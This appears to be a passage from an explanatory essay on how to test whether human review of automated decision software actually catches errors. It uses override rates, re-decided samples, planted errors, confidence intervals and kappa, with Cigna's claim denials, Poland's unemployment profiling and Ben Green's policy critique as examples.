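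Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said nobody was refused care, because the reviews took place after treatment. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Patients in California filed a class action over the system in July 2023.

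### Reading an override rate

Poland's 0.58% looks damning, but it would be a good result if the software had put only 0.5% of people in the wrong profile. With the letters used earlier (e for the share of outputs that are wrong, c for the catch rate and f for the share of correct outputs that reviewers override),

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Even if every override is right, the catch rate can't exceed the override rate divided by e. For an override rate of 0.58%, this gives the following limits.

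| Share of outputs that are wrong | Highest possible catch rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100% |
| 2% | 29% |
| 10% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 1.9% |

An organisation that hasn't measured its software's error rate can't tell which row it is in.

A high override rate is also hard to interpret. Some regulators warn in their guidance that if people agree with the software too often, their decisions may count as automated. Ben Green criticises this approach in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, because most studies find that people's overrides make decisions worse. If a manager required staff to override 5% of outputs from software that is wrong 1% of the time, at least four in five overrides would be mistakes. Green argues that an agency should improve or abandon software that needs many overrides.

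A count of overrides also misses decisions that people make earlier. The Polish questionnaire listed 22 reasons why someone might find it hard to take a job, but homelessness wasn't one of them. Some counsellors ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. Others made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes staff who worked around the software without openly correcting it. Their judgement affected the result, for better or worse, but the count of changed profiles would not show it.

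### Deciding a sample again without the output

The housing agency can measure the error rate by having people decide some of its claims again. An auditor draws 400 closed claims at random and removes the software's output, the original caseworker's decision and any notes that reveal either. Experienced caseworkers then decide the claims from the documents. If their answer differs from the software's output or the original decision, a specialist makes the final decision without knowing the source of each answer.

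Suppose the software turns out to have been wrong on 40 of 400 claims. The original caseworkers overrode it on 10 of those 40 and on 4 of the other 360.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Override rate | 14 of 400, or 3.5% |
| Software's error rate | 40 of 400, or 10% |
| Catch rate | 10 of 40, or 25% |
| False overrides | 4 of 360, or 1.1% |
| Errors left after review | 34 of 400, or 8.5% |

If the manager had seen only the 3.5% and believed the software was wrong about 3% of the time, she would have had no reason to worry.

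The specialist is necessary because the second caseworker makes mistakes too. If the software and the second caseworker are each wrong on 5% of claims, independently of each other, about half of their disagreements will be due to the caseworker's mistakes. Counting every disagreement as a software error would make the software's error rate look nearly twice as high as it is.

This test uses real errors, including kinds nobody has thought of. But it can't reveal a fact that is missing from the file, such as a payslip the claimant never sent. The agency would have to contact some of the claimants to find such facts.

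### Planting known errors

Airports test their baggage screeners continually. The X-ray machine inserts the image of a weapon into the picture of a real bag, and then tells the screener that it was a test. A benefits agency could do something similar:

1. An auditor copies closed claims whose correct result specialists have confirmed, and changes the names and other personal details.
2. She makes the output wrong in a way that the software is known to go wrong, for example by counting arrears as regular pay.
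3. She puts the files into the ordinary queue, along with some copies whose output is correct, and blocks any letter or payment that would follow.
4. The log records whether the caseworker accepts or overrides each output, and the caseworker learns the answer immediately afterwards.
5. The auditor counts catches for each kind of error, and false overrides on the correct copies.

Staff should know that the agency runs such tests, but not which files are tests. Someone must also reply when a caseworker asks an invented claimant for a missing payslip, or staff will soon recognise the test files. The planted errors must be about as hard to spot as real ones. If the auditor uses absurd incomes, caseworkers will catch nearly all of them, and the agency will learn little about how they handle arrears.

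Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors. The observed catch rate is 60%, and its standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 6.9 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval, the usual measure of a plausible range, extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 46% to 74%. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, is 46% to 72%, and the table uses this method. The table's figures are for an auditor who plants one error per 100 files, to keep errors roughly as rare as they would be with good software.

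| Planted errors | Caught | Plausible catch rates | Files reviewed during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 31% to 83% | 1,000 |
| 50 | 30 | 46% to 72% | 5,000 |
| 200 | 120 | 53% to 67% | 20,000 |
| 400 | 240 | 55% to 65% | 40,000 |

At 500 claims a day, with an error planted in one claim in 100, it takes ten working days to plant 50 errors. Planting them more often would give a result sooner, but people notice common errors more readily than rare ones, so the test would probably overstate how many errors reviewers normally catch.

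Fifty errors are enough to show that reviewers miss a good many, but not to settle finer questions. If reviewers caught 35 of 50 after a training course, the improvement from 60% to 70% could easily be chance. Ten errors each are far too few to rank individual caseworkers. If reviewers override 2% of correct outputs, a catch rate of 72% means that review reduces total errors only when the software is wrong more than 2.7% of the time. With a catch rate of 46%, that threshold rises to 4.2%. The test therefore can't show whether review helps or harms when the software is wrong 3.5% of the time. The uncertainty is also larger than the formula gives if a few caseworkers handle most of the planted files, because one careless person then affects many of the results.

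### Time, agreement, appeals and totals

Records that the agency already has, or can collect cheaply, can show where to look more closely.

The time spent on a case can show that nobody read the file. No doctor, for example, can open a patient's record in 1.2 seconds. A longer time doesn't prove that the file was read, because a caseworker who spends nine minutes on a claim may have been doing something else. The agency could time a few careful colleagues to find the shortest time in which anyone can read the documents, then count the reviews that took less. An average can hide these short reviews. If a caseworker accepts nine claims in five seconds each and spends ten minutes on the tenth, the average is more than a minute.

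The agency can also give the same 100 claims to two caseworkers separately. Suppose each overrides five outputs, but they have only one of those in common. They agree on 92 claims, which sounds impressive. But two people who each picked five claims at random would agree on about 90.5. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16

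A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these two reviewers hardly agree about which outputs are wrong. Even high agreement wouldn't prove them right, since both may be deferring to the same output.

Appeals reveal errors only in the cases that people appeal. Cigna estimated in an internal document that 5% of people would appeal against a PXDX denial. For 300,000 denials, that would be 15,000 appeals. If half of them succeeded (an invented figure), Cigna would know that at least 7,500 denials, or 2.5%, were wrong, but not how many of the other 285,000 were.

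Who hears the appeal also matters. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on the grounds that van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. If Cigna had counted only the internal appeal, it would have recorded the denial as correct.

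Finally, the agency should compare totals by group in the software's outputs and in the decisions after review. The Polish audit office found that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be put in the third profile. If the gap between groups is as wide after review as before it, the reviewers are not correcting it.

### Checklists and experiments

Regulators will have to decide how much of this to require. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to test whether an organisation meets the EU AI Act's human-oversight requirements. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to check whether the organisation has told reviewers about automation bias, trained them in the system's limits and given them a stop button. In the second, an empirical test, reviewers work with the system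 for a set period, and the tester measures whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly.

A checklist is cheap, and any auditor can use it. But it can confirm that the organisation has given training without showing that anyone learned from it, and there is always another requirement that could be added, such as a limit on the length of reviewers' shifts. Experiments measure results directly, but they need people who know how to run them, and the findings may not hold in another office or after a software update. Langer and colleagues also point out that some requirements, such as fairness, have no agreed right answer to test against. Without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could justify after the fact whatever it had done.

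They suggest combining checklists and experiments, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. That approach would miss some of the worst cases, because a bad review can clearly pass a checklist. At Cigna, every denial carried a qualified doctor's signature, and, according to a former official who helped conceive the system, the company's lawyers had approved it. A checklist would have revealed the problem only if it had covered whether doctors opened the patient's file, and for how long.

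Langer and colleagues offer arguments but no data, so it is still unclear how much time testing would take. A large office may be able to spare the time. At nine minutes per claim, re-deciding 400 claims and reviewing 50 planted ones takes about 68 hours. If preparing each planted file takes another hour, the total is just under 120 hours, about what the housing agency's twenty caseworkers spend on review in a day. A firm that hires twenty people a year would have too few cases to run such a test. Its software supplier could test reviewers from many customers together, although the result would be less informative about any one customer.

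### Should an organisation have to prove it first?

Green would require evidence that human review works before anyone uses the software. Of the 41 policies he reviewed, some restrict decisions made "solely" by software, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some demand "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all three approaches rely on people to do something that research suggests they can't do reliably, and that the policies also reassure the public that flawed software is safe to use.

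Green's main example is *Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), in which the state's supreme court accepted risk scores because judges kept their discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no point in using one if it may only support sentences that judges would have reached anyway. In his view, relying on judges' discretion let the court avoid deciding whether the score was good enough to use.

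He also argues that these policies move responsibility from the leaders who choose a system to the staff who operate it. The letter refusing van Terheyden's claim carried the name of a doctor who, according to ProPublica, would not have seen his records. Cigna's managers had decided which tests went on the list. When they considered adding a nerve test in 2014, they estimated that this would cause more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million.

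Green proposes that a government agency should be allowed to use an algorithm with human review only after justifying in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. The agency would need evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions and that the planned review works. If the evidence is insufficient, the agency should not use the algorithm. Otherwise, it must publish the justification and get approval through a democratic process before it starts.

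The best reply to Green is that he blames people for failures that often come from how organisations set up their work. He gives only half a sentence to the study of Allegheny County's hotline, where call workers caught many wrong scores. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, argues that earlier research focused on the limits of human thinking and neglected staff's working conditions. It found that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shaped how counsellors oversaw the software. A counsellor with five minutes per person and a warning on her screen might change very few profiles however good her judgement was, but an agency can give her more time and remove the warning.

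This reply convincingly rebuts the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but it strengthens Green's demand for evidence. If the same kind of review works in one office and fails in another, lawmakers can't assume that it will work in any particular office, and each agency has to test its own. The Polish case also suggests why this testing should come before a system is used. Auditors, campaigners and a court eventually challenged the system, but job centres had been using it for five years by the time it ended.

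A review that works in a test before launch may stop working when conditions change. An agency could pass the test with well-rested caseworkers and short queues, then double the caseworkers' workload. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuous assessment of whether human control is effective. Green's approval could therefore expire after a year, or whenever the software or the workload changes substantially, unless the agency publishes a new catch rate.
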